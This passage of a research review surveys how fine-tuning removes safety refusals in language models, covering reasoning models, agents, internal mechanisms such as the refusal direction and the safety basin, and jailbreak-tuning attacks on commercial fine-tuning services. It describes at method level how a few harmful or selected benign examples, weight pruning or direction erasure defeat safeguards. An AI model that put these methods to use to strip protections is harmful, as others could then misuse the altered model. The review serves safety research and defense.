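| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model was not quite statistically significant. When unsafe material in the visible reasoning was counted as well as in the answer, the increases were larger, at 5 to 13 percentage points, and significant at every size. Reasoning therefore seems to make these models somewhat less safe, but the effect is far smaller than the increases of 13 to 44 points that followed reasoning training in *Safety Tax*. Most of those increases probably came from the training rather than from the reasoning itself.

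Reasoning models can be safe. Latif and colleagues also tracked OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The final reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests on one test, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary chat version and 39.0% for the pretrained model both were built from. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared 32 open models, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. Safety seems to depend on whether the training included safety examples.

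#### What it costs to restore refusals

The lower half of the *Safety Tax* table shows how much reasoning accuracy models lose when safety training comes last. Training s1.1 on short refusals removed nearly all its harmful answers but cut its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below its level before any reasoning training. Training it on reasoned refusals preserved more accuracy (56.3%), but the model still answered almost a third of harmful prompts. For LIMO, reasoned refusals did not reduce harmfulness and lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points.

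Researchers call this drop in reasoning ability the safety tax, and later work suggests that it depends heavily on the method. Huang and colleagues updated every weight, whereas *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained refusals with LoRA and reports similar safety with reasoning close to the original, even at rank 1. This is plausibly because refusing is a simple behavior that needs only a small change to the weights, so a method that permits only small changes can teach it without affecting much else. Yong and Bach avoided most of the problem by mixing in safety data from the start. With just 50 examples of reasoning about safety in its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance.

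#### Reasoning after an attack

Those experiments used harmless training data, but in *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) trained a reasoning model on 240 harmful examples. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training raised its share of harmful answers from 2% of prompts to 96%. The same training raised the share from 8% to 78% in Mistral 7B, which does not write out its reasoning.

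Before the attack, the model would often start to engage with a request, identify the danger in its reasoning and stop. After the attack, its reasoning seldom mentioned safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. Reasoning can also make a compliant model more useful to an attacker. The attacked model sometimes took on a role such as biomedical researcher and reasoned as an expert would, and it worked through requests that Mistral had misunderstood. Xu and colleagues give these misunderstandings as the main reason for Mistral's lower score.

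This was a preliminary experiment with 100 test prompts, and the two models differ in more than reasoning. The starting figure of 2% is surprisingly low compared with the 50.7% that Huang and colleagues measured for a larger DeepSeek-trained model, so the prompts or the scoring must have been quite different. Still, the model that refused more at the start ended up refusing less, which is a reason not to infer a model's resistance to fine-tuning from its ordinary safety scores.

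Visible reasoning can also reveal harmful content, with or without an attack. Xu and colleagues found cases in which the original model included some of the harmful content in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. A test that scores only final answers would miss this.

### Languages, subjects and images

The clearest result on languages still comes from Yang and colleagues, whose English-only attack also removed most of a Llama 2 model's refusals in Chinese and French. This suggests that refusals in different languages share much of the same mechanism, since English examples should have left the other refusals mostly intact if the model had learned to refuse separately in each language. Chinese and French are widely used, however, so the experiment doesn't show how far this extends to languages that are rare in the training data.

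Harmful training data on one subject can also weaken refusals on another. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a coding model, on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about code and one made up of general harmful requests. All three weakened the model's refusals to write harmful code, and the general dataset did the most damage on every test, with attack success rates between 92% and 98%. A provider therefore can't tell from the subject of the uploaded data which refusals are at risk.

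Adding image input to a language model can weaken the refusals it learned on text in two ways. Developers commonly attach an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into the same kind of internal numbers that the language model uses for words, and then train the combined system on pictures with questions and answers. First, if this training updates the language model's weights, it is another round of benign fine-tuning. Second, the safety training covered harmful requests in words, so a picture that conveys the same request may produce internal activity that the model never learned to associate with refusing. Audio input raises the same difficulty. This second problem would remain even if developers froze the language model, so text-only safety tests are not enough for such a system.

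Models that accept images also become less safe when developers train them to reason, according to 2025 work by Fang and colleagues cited in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by clicking through websites or running code. Developers often fine-tune models on records of successfully completed tasks to make them better agents.

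Hahm, Min and colleagues (*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, 2025) trained five models on harmless records of this kind and then gave them harmful tasks. They trained the three open-weight models on web browsing and coding in separate runs, and the two commercial models only on coding.

| Model | Tasks | Harmful tasks completed, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
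|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8% | 61.9% | 31.7% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0% | 54.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3% | 57.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

The open-weight models also completed 9 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful coding tasks after training.

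Hahm and colleagues describe all of this as a loss of safety, but the last two columns suggest two different effects. Llama and Gemini lost most of their refusals. GLM and Qwen, which had rarely refused before training, refused slightly more web tasks afterward, yet completed two to four times as many harmful ones. A likely explanation is that they had previously tried these tasks and failed because they couldn't operate the websites well enough. The distinction matters little to someone deploying such an agent, but it affects the choice of defense, because protecting existing refusals would not have helped much with GLM or Qwen.

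The low refusal rates before training also show that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor predictor of its refusals as an agent. Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-trained chat model, refused fewer than a third of the harmful web tasks before fine-tuning. Conversational safety training teaches a model to answer harmful questions with an apology, whereas an agent receives its instruction with a web page and a list of permitted actions, and is expected to output an action. Many of the individual steps, such as filling in a form, also look harmless.

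Agent training widens this gap. All of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model gave most of the probability at the start of its response to words that begin a task step, which left little for words that begin a refusal.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides some independent support. It compares agents fine-tuned on different synthetic records of tool use, some produced by a model instructed to act harmfully. The agents' scores fell by similar amounts on four general tests, covering dangerous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but the agents differed clearly in how often they misbehaved when acting. Anyone who relied on the test scores would have judged them about equally safe. The comparison is indirect, because none of the four tests measures refusals. Removing the harmful actions from the training records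 did not remove the misbehavior.

#### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some agents generate their own training data, so nobody chooses or checks the examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In one method, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. In another, it generates simulated environments and planning tasks for training an agent. Safety scores fell in every model they tested, up to 70 billion parameters. When they repeated the first method and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety drifted downward throughout. Some of these models had received little or no safety training beforehand, so they had less safe behavior to lose than a finished chat model would.

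A third agent learned to use a computer by practicing on tasks that it had recently failed. The original version refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Shao and colleagues also found a large drop in refusals without any training. They had a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder write notes on strategies that had worked in past tasks, then supplied those notes along with new requests. The agent's refusal rate on harmful coding tasks fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases. Because the weights did not change, no defense that protects or repairs weights would have prevented this, and a safety test of the model without its notes would not have detected it.

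## Measurements inside the model: why a few training steps are enough

Meta used about 100,000 examples to teach Llama 2 to refuse, and fine-tuning on ten harmful ones can undo most of that training. Researchers have looked inside open-weight models, mostly small ones, to find out why, and have proposed four overlapping explanations. Safety training may change little beyond the opening of an answer. Refusing may depend on a small part of the model. The model may keep refusing until its weights have moved a certain distance, then abruptly stop. Safety training may also leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place.

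Some studies track an internal quantity during fine-tuning and find that it changes as refusals disappear. This evidence is only correlational, because many other things inside the model also change during training. Other studies deliberately change one thing inside the model and test whether refusals change, which provides causal evidence.

### The opening of an answer

Safety-trained models usually begin their refusals with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety training is shallow, meaning it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

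The pretrained Llama 2 7B has had no safety training, but making its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, so a model can complete one even without safety training. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

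Qi and colleagues then compared the pretrained and chat versions of each model token by token, along the text of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two models' predictions for the next token are:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probabilities and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same words as the pretrained one. Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 56.1% of the time when given the first 20.

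Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also mostly changed the model's predictions for the first tokens of its responses. The chat model gave very little probability to openings that comply with harmful requests, so the loss and gradients were largest on those tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

All of that is correlational, but Qi and colleagues also intervened. They repeated the attack with a penalty that held the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original, and only loosely restrained the rest. The attack success rate ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and for Gemma at 1.9% instead of 81.6%. This is good causal evidence that the attack works largely by changing the opening. (The penalty can also serve as a fine-tuning-stage defense.)

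Shallowness can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to go back to refusing partway through a harmful answer. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded only 2.8% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safety training, although less completely in several cases. Fine-tuning can also change the model's predictions for later tokens.

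The depth of safety training also depends on how developers do it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that presents the examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average. Even when a model's refusals are shallow, its internal activity may still distinguish harmful text much later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the model's internal activity there. That activity separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the answer had run, so the shallow part is the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

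### Few directions and few weights

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. One can think of such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of a concept as a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

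$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusals best on separate test instructions.

They tested the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they erased the part of the activations along $r$, and refused harmless requests when they added $r$. Asked for the benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely affected other abilities. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, dropped by one to four points in the largest models of each family.

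The single-direction account of refusal is a little too simple. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the erasure and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, which leaves a fair number unexplained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ but share a common core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which whole cones of directions control refusal. It also describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. A model can apparently keep the first while losing the second.

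Refusal also seems to depend on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every weight in two Llama 2 chat models an importance score,

$$I(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} L|$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. They computed it once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then picked out weights that mattered for refusals but not for the rest. Setting these to zero, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.50, against 0.58 originally. By contrast, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) notes in reviewing such results, changing a random 3% of weights has a negligible effect.

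If refusals depended only on those weights, freezing them should stop an attack. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety and training the others on harmless data from Alpaca.

| Weights frozen | Attack success after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

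Freezing weights slowed the damage from ten examples but had almost no effect against a hundred, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. (These rates are far above the 13% that He and colleagues found with 100 random Alpaca examples, partly because Wei and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.) So removing the critical weights is enough to destroy refusals, but an attack can succeed without changing them. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways to bypass the original mechanism. One way to picture this is with the refusal direction. Many weights in many layers affect how strongly the activations lie along it, so training can reduce that strength by changing whichever weights aren't frozen.

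### An illustration with numbers

A toy calculation shows how steep gradients and a shared internal feature combine. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any model.

Let the refusal margin $m$ determine the probability of refusing a request:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin $m$ of 4 gives a refusal probability $P$ of 98%. Training on a willing answer uses the loss $-\log(1 - P)$, whose slope with respect to $m$ is $P$. With a step size of 1, each harmful example therefore lowers $m$ by $P = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. If a second request never appears in training but shares 80% of the same internal feature, its margin falls by 80% as much.

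| Steps | Margin on the trained request | Refusal, trained request | Refusal, unseen request sharing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.02 | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 89% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 76% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 60% | 76% |
| 5 | −0.19 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | −1.67 | 16% | 37% |

A request that shares none of the feature stays at 98% throughout.

The margin falls fastest at the start because the loss gradient is largest when the model is confidently wrong about the training example. In this setup, a model that refuses very firmly therefore gets larger updates, and its firmness does not protect it. The first two steps remove almost half of the margin but lower refusals by only nine points, so someone testing the model at that stage would see little wrong.

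The unseen request shows how a narrow dataset can do broad damage, as when the English-only attack also removed refusals in Chinese and French. Real models have many such features, and nobody knows the shares in advance.

### Tracking refusal directions during an attack

Arditi and colleagues showed that the refusal direction controls refusals, but they did not fine-tune anything, so their experiments can't show that harmful fine-tuning works through that direction. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked the relevant directions while training Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples.

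Before training, they extracted a cone, a small set of directions that together control refusal in the original model. At each checkpoint they then took four measurements on harmful requests:

- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the activations and the original refusal directions.
- Refusal magnitude is how strongly the activations lie along those directions, relative to the start.
- Cone drift compares the original directions with ones extracted afresh from the trained model, and is 0 if they span the same space.
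- Interference is the length of the part of a training update that lies along the refusal directions, divided by the length of the whole update.

| Checkpoint | Alignment | Refusal magnitude | Cone drift | Interference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

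Harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and less, and the directions also moved. At first the activity was spread almost evenly over four directions, but by the end one of them accounted for about half of it. The changes were largest around the middle of the network.

The final figures match the paper's results for ReFT, which keeps the weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations. Ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples led to higher attack success rates, between 69% and 75%.

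The interference figure is the most informative. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so a random update would have only about 3% of its length along any four of them. The measured value of 46% means that training affected refusal far more than chance would predict. Asif and Amiri conclude that the model is not simply forgetting in general.

The table shows only a correlation, but they also intervened by penalizing any edit that lay along the refusal directions. As they raised the penalty's strength in five stages, the final attack success rate fell from 41% to 27%, 17%, 12%, 9% and 7%, while average performance on ordinary tasks slipped from 0.781 to 0.749. This steady response is decent causal evidence. It would be stronger with a control that protected an equally large set of random directions, since any penalty might slow the learning of harmful answers. The absolute rates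 should also be read with caution, because elsewhere in the paper the protected model's rate is 0.9% to 2.0%, lower than the 7% measured here before any fine-tuning.

### The safety basin

Another group of studies ignores activations and asks how far the weights can move before refusals fail. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of growing size to the weights of four open-weight chat models:

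$$f(\alpha) = S(\theta + \alpha \hat{d})$$

Here $\theta$ is the original set of weights, $\hat{d}$ is a random direction scaled to the size of each layer's weights, $\alpha$ is the distance moved, and $S$ is the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests. The rate stayed flat near the original weights, then jumped almost like a step past a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Ordinary ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually, and the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing.

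Some of the sudden change may come from how they measured it. They always took the model's most likely next token, so an answer flips from refusal to compliance as soon as a willing opening becomes more likely than a refusal. In the illustration above, that would happen between the fourth and fifth steps, even though the margin falls smoothly.

A bigger difficulty is that fine-tuning moves weights in a particular direction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path that training takes. They therefore also measured refusals in the plane containing that path, and found that five passes over 100 harmful examples moved Llama 2 7B Chat out of the basin. Adding 100 safe examples kept the model inside. These measurements show what happened to the model, but not why harmful data pushes it toward the edge.

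Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AsFT* that, within the basin, the weights can move a long way along the line from the model without safety training to the safety-trained one, but only a short way in the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes. This would explain how a model can survive large random changes to its weights yet fail after six training steps. It also makes the basin's width under random changes a doubtful guide to how well a model resists harmful fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in a larger model, whereas Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned more from harmful data.

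*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the basin to derive a guaranteed minimum level of safety after fine-tuning. It first establishes by statistical testing that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight. The minimum derived from this result falls as fine-tuning moves the weights further. It applies to the fine-tuned model with the same noise added, so it is weaker evidence about the model people would actually run, which has no added noise.

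Benign fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's weights as it trained on Dolly and lost its refusals, slowly at first and then suddenly. They defined a danger direction as the change in weights produced by training on harmful data. Harmless training moved the weights steadily along this direction, and hardly at all along a matching safety direction. Most of the movement came early, during the slow decline in refusals. Safety collapsed only after the movement had begun to slow, as one would expect if the model had reached the edge of a safe region.

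They also moved the original model's weights along the danger direction by hand, and safety declined steadily. This is causal evidence, but the result is not very surprising because the direction leads toward a model trained to be harmful. The more interesting finding, that harmless data moves the weights the same way, is correlational.

### Knowledge that never went away

A few examples are enough for these attacks because they only need to change whether the model uses its knowledge. Teaching it how to do harm would take far more data. The clearest evidence that models already have this knowledge comes from the experiments by Arditi and colleagues. Their method uses harmful requests but no harmful answers, and it involves no training, so whatever the models then wrote must have come from what they already knew. The pretrained Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues tested also answered most harmful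 requests before anyone had trained it to refuse or to comply.

The ability to recognize harm also seems to survive fine-tuning. After Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples with LoRA, the model complied with about 70% of the requests in AdvBench, but its answers scored 0.89 for showing awareness that the request was harmful. Yong and Bach found the same in reasoning models.

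This account does not explain why the old behavior returns so easily. One proposal, called elasticity, is that models revert toward their pretrained behavior because pretraining used so much more data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention this idea.

### Why harmless data does damage

Fine-tuning a model on compliant answers to harmful requests directly trains it not to refuse. Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can also weaken refusals.

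The simplest candidate explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) both describe the loss of refusals as forgetting. In the second, attack success rose after Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were trained on mathematics, sentiment and code. If forgetting is the cause, very different tasks should do similar damage, and in one comparison they did. Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics, medical questions and general instructions, and attack success rates on three safety tests were all between 33% and 40%.

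But if forgetting were the whole explanation, any 100 examples from the same dataset should do about equal damage, and the ones that He and colleagues selected did far more than random ones. Forgetting also doesn't explain why the model loses its refusals but keeps most of its other abilities. The shallow openings and the narrow basin might explain that, in which case they would be the explanation rather than forgetting.

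A more specific idea is that the task and safety pull the weights in opposite directions. If $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the gradients of the two losses, one small training step on the task changes the safety loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

When the two gradients conflict, their product is negative and the safety loss rises. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by choosing harmless examples according to how much they conflicted, and found that more conflict led to more damage. But even the 100 examples with the least conflict produced attack success rates above 52%, regardless of how the model had been safety-trained. Because the researchers chose the data, this evidence is causal. It suggests that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. The formula holds only for small steps,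 so a dataset that looks compatible with safety at the start may conflict with it later in training.

The remaining explanation is that the fine-tuning data resembles either harmful data, as in the selection by He and colleagues, or the data used for safety training, as in work by Hsiung and colleagues. These two kinds of similarity could be nearly the same, since safety data consists largely of harmful requests. The selection experiment provides causal evidence in Llama 2, but the ranking used to select the data did poorly in later trials by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also argues that the damage depends on the task in ways that simple similarity can't predict.

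The matched experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* suggests a narrower kind of similarity, since the damage came from harmless requests that the model initially refused. In the measurements from *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, however, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among the ones it answered, not near the harmful ones. If they share a feature with harmful requests, it may not be the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, so answering them may not cause damage by weakening that direction.

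General drift is probably enough to do harm by itself, and the content of the data probably affects how quickly the harm happens. If so, selecting the data carefully would reduce the damage without preventing it, as He and colleagues found on GSM8K.

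## Tests of commercial fine-tuning services

The studies in the previous section measured weights and activations, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private for their commercial models. Outsiders can still test those models as paying customers of a hosted fine-tuning service. Researchers have done this since 2023 and have removed most refusals from all three companies' models.

### What an outside tester can see and control

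The tester chooses the training data and a few settings. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) could set only the number of epochs, or complete passes over the data. The tester then learns whether the company accepts the data and how the trained model answers. The company does not reveal the weights or the exact rules of its data check, and it may not say whether it trains every weight or only a LoRA adapter. It may also filter the model's answers before the tester sees them.

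This makes failed attacks hard to interpret. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, trained GPT-4o on four datasets with no openly harmful content. One raised the share of harmful answers from 8.6% to 57%, but the other three lowered it to between 1.3% and 6%. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones. But that same month Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, also attacked GPT-4o and complained that a simple filter on its answers would have stopped their attacks. OpenAI may have had a filter that caught some answers and missed others, but outsiders couldn't check.

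A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it means the company's protections together failed to stop it. But the result applies only to one service at one time. Google, for instance, offered Gemini through two services whose safety behavior differed substantially. Companies also change their checks, and some attacks from 2023 no longer worked by 2025.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

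Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI on red-teaming, a deliberate search for weaknesses. They trained GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples, which raised the number of harmful answers to 59 test requests from 4 (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). The model's MMLU score fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%, and it lost at most three points on any of the five ability tests. The researchers estimated the total cost, including labor, at under $245.

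The test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, so the 94.9% figure may be too high for unfamiliar requests. The model answered 10 of 16 harder requests immediately and the other 6 after further conversation.

OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful prompts out of uploads, but the 340 examples still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's filter did block its openly harmful datasets for GPT-4. Data that the filter accepted as benign still raised the model's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

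*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) came out of work done through OpenAI's red-teaming program, and OpenAI had more than 90 days' notice before the paper was published. By then, OpenAI allowed only trusted commercial partners to fine-tune GPT-4, so the public could not have repeated the attack.

### FAR.AI's 2025 study

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which followed their interim report, *Illusory Safety*. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in California. They chose the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Anthropic's was available through Amazon's Bedrock service.

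| Model | Extent of testing | Did the service screen training data? | MMLU after jailbreak-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Full | Yes | Similar |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Full | Yes | Lower |
| GPT-4o | Full | Yes | Similar |
| GPT-4o mini | Full | Yes | Similar |
| GPT-4 | Partial | Yes | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Full | No | Not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Full | No | Not reported |
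| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Partial | No | Not reported |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Full, except for blocked runs | Yes | Not reported |

Murphy and colleagues compared plain harmful training with jailbreak-tuning, which makes a model especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. Their main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three epochs. Training a commercial model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The researchers then gave each model 60 requests from StrongREJECT and had GPT-4o mini score the answers.

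The strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning raised the average harmfulness score to about 0.8 or more. Because no answer can score above 1, an average of 0.8 means the model answered at least 80% of the requests. Plain harmful training raised GPT-4o's score to only about 0.35, while a milder kind of jailbreak-tuning raised it to 0.7 or more. The same comparison can't be made for Claude 3 Haiku because Amazon's checks blocked the plain harmful training.

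The jailbreaks alone don't explain these scores. They had limited effect on models that hadn't been fine-tuned, and using them after plain harmful fine-tuning produced only part of the effect. Several strong jailbreak prompts from other work scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. That comparison is slightly unfair, since some of those methods rely on repeated attempts and got only one.

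The choice of attack made a large difference for GPT-4. In a smaller test with less harmful data, plain training raised its score to 0.03–0.06, while different kinds of jailbreak-tuning raised it to 0.20–0.55. A company that tested only plain harmful training at that level would have thought the model fairly safe.

Nobody has fully explained the difference. *Illusory Safety* suggests that jailbreak-tuning concentrates the training on one weak point. Trials on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, where researchers could vary the settings more freely, suggest that its advantage depends on the amount of training. In these trials, all the attacks ended up about equally harmful once there was enough harmful data and training. GPT-4o may therefore have scored only 0.35 because it had too little plain harmful training.

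#### Capability and real harm

Murphy and colleagues tested the capabilities of four OpenAI models on 570 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. The other three scored about the same after jailbreak-tuning as before. A score near 80% on 570 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small loss. They report no MMLU results for the Google and Anthropic models.

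These experiments show that a paying customer could get past the checks the companies had in place, at little cost. They don't measure how much harm someone could do with the altered models, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct or complete, and MMLU tests only general knowledge. In the interim work, one attacked version of a DeepSeek reasoning model scored over 0.93 on StrongREJECT even though it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become noticeably worse.

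*Illusory Safety* calls the evidence on real-world harm mixed. It argues that AI models have contributed to terrorism, suicide and other harms, but that people can also cause these harms without AI.

### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Murphy and colleagues report that several newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. Their clearest evidence comes from two Google models. Google did not screen the training data, so the researchers could compare their standard dataset with an entirely harmful one. Switching to the harmful dataset raised the harmfulness of Gemini 1.5 Flash by around 50 percentage points, but that of Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, because the newer model was already close to the maximum after training on the standard dataset.

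This is good evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash was easier to attack than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it doesn't establish that newer models are generally easier to attack. The study tested only one Anthropic model, so there was no older version to compare it with. It tested several OpenAI models, but under the strongest attack they all scored near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see. GPT-4, the oldest of them, was only partially tested.

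Gemini 2.0 Flash may have scored higher partly because it writes better answers, not because it was more willing to help. It was also the most vulnerable to some jailbreak prompts before any fine-tuning, which suggests that its original safety training may have been weaker. Bowen and colleagues found that larger open-weight models generally learned more from harmful data. This makes a trend by release date plausible, but their finding is about model size.

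### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Amazon were already screening training data when FAR.AI ran its tests. Their checks did stop some attacks. Besides the blocked runs on Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI rejected openly harmful data that Kazdan and colleagues tried to use on GPT-4o. The attack that did work on GPT-4o also raised Claude 3 Haiku's share of harmful answers from 1.3% to 72%. OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. (How screening works, and why harmful training can still get through, is the subject of a later section.)

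Google's service, Vertex AI, did not screen training data at the time. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, had listed safety measures for both Google's and Amazon's services in a review of AI companies. The review gave no details of Google's measures, so it is unclear whether they included checks on training data.

In April 2025, Google restricted some training settings in response to *Fun-tuning* (2025), an attack that used the fine-tuning service to develop prompts against Gemini. There is little reason to expect this change to stop harmful fine-tuning, which is a different attack.

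FAR.AI's researchers shared their findings with some of the affected companies before publication to give them time to add safeguards. They had already urged the companies to filter the answers of fine-tuned models, which would at least force attackers to use more sophisticated methods. OpenAI has since announced that it is winding down self-serve fine-tuning altogether, without attributing the decision to these attacks.

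### Tests from 2026 and the current models

In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (January 2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues reported successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano. They fine-tuned the models on harmless data designed to weaken refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of answers that a judge model rated safe fell from 99.6% to 54.0% on AdvBench, and by 35 and 45 percentage points on two other sets of harmful requests.

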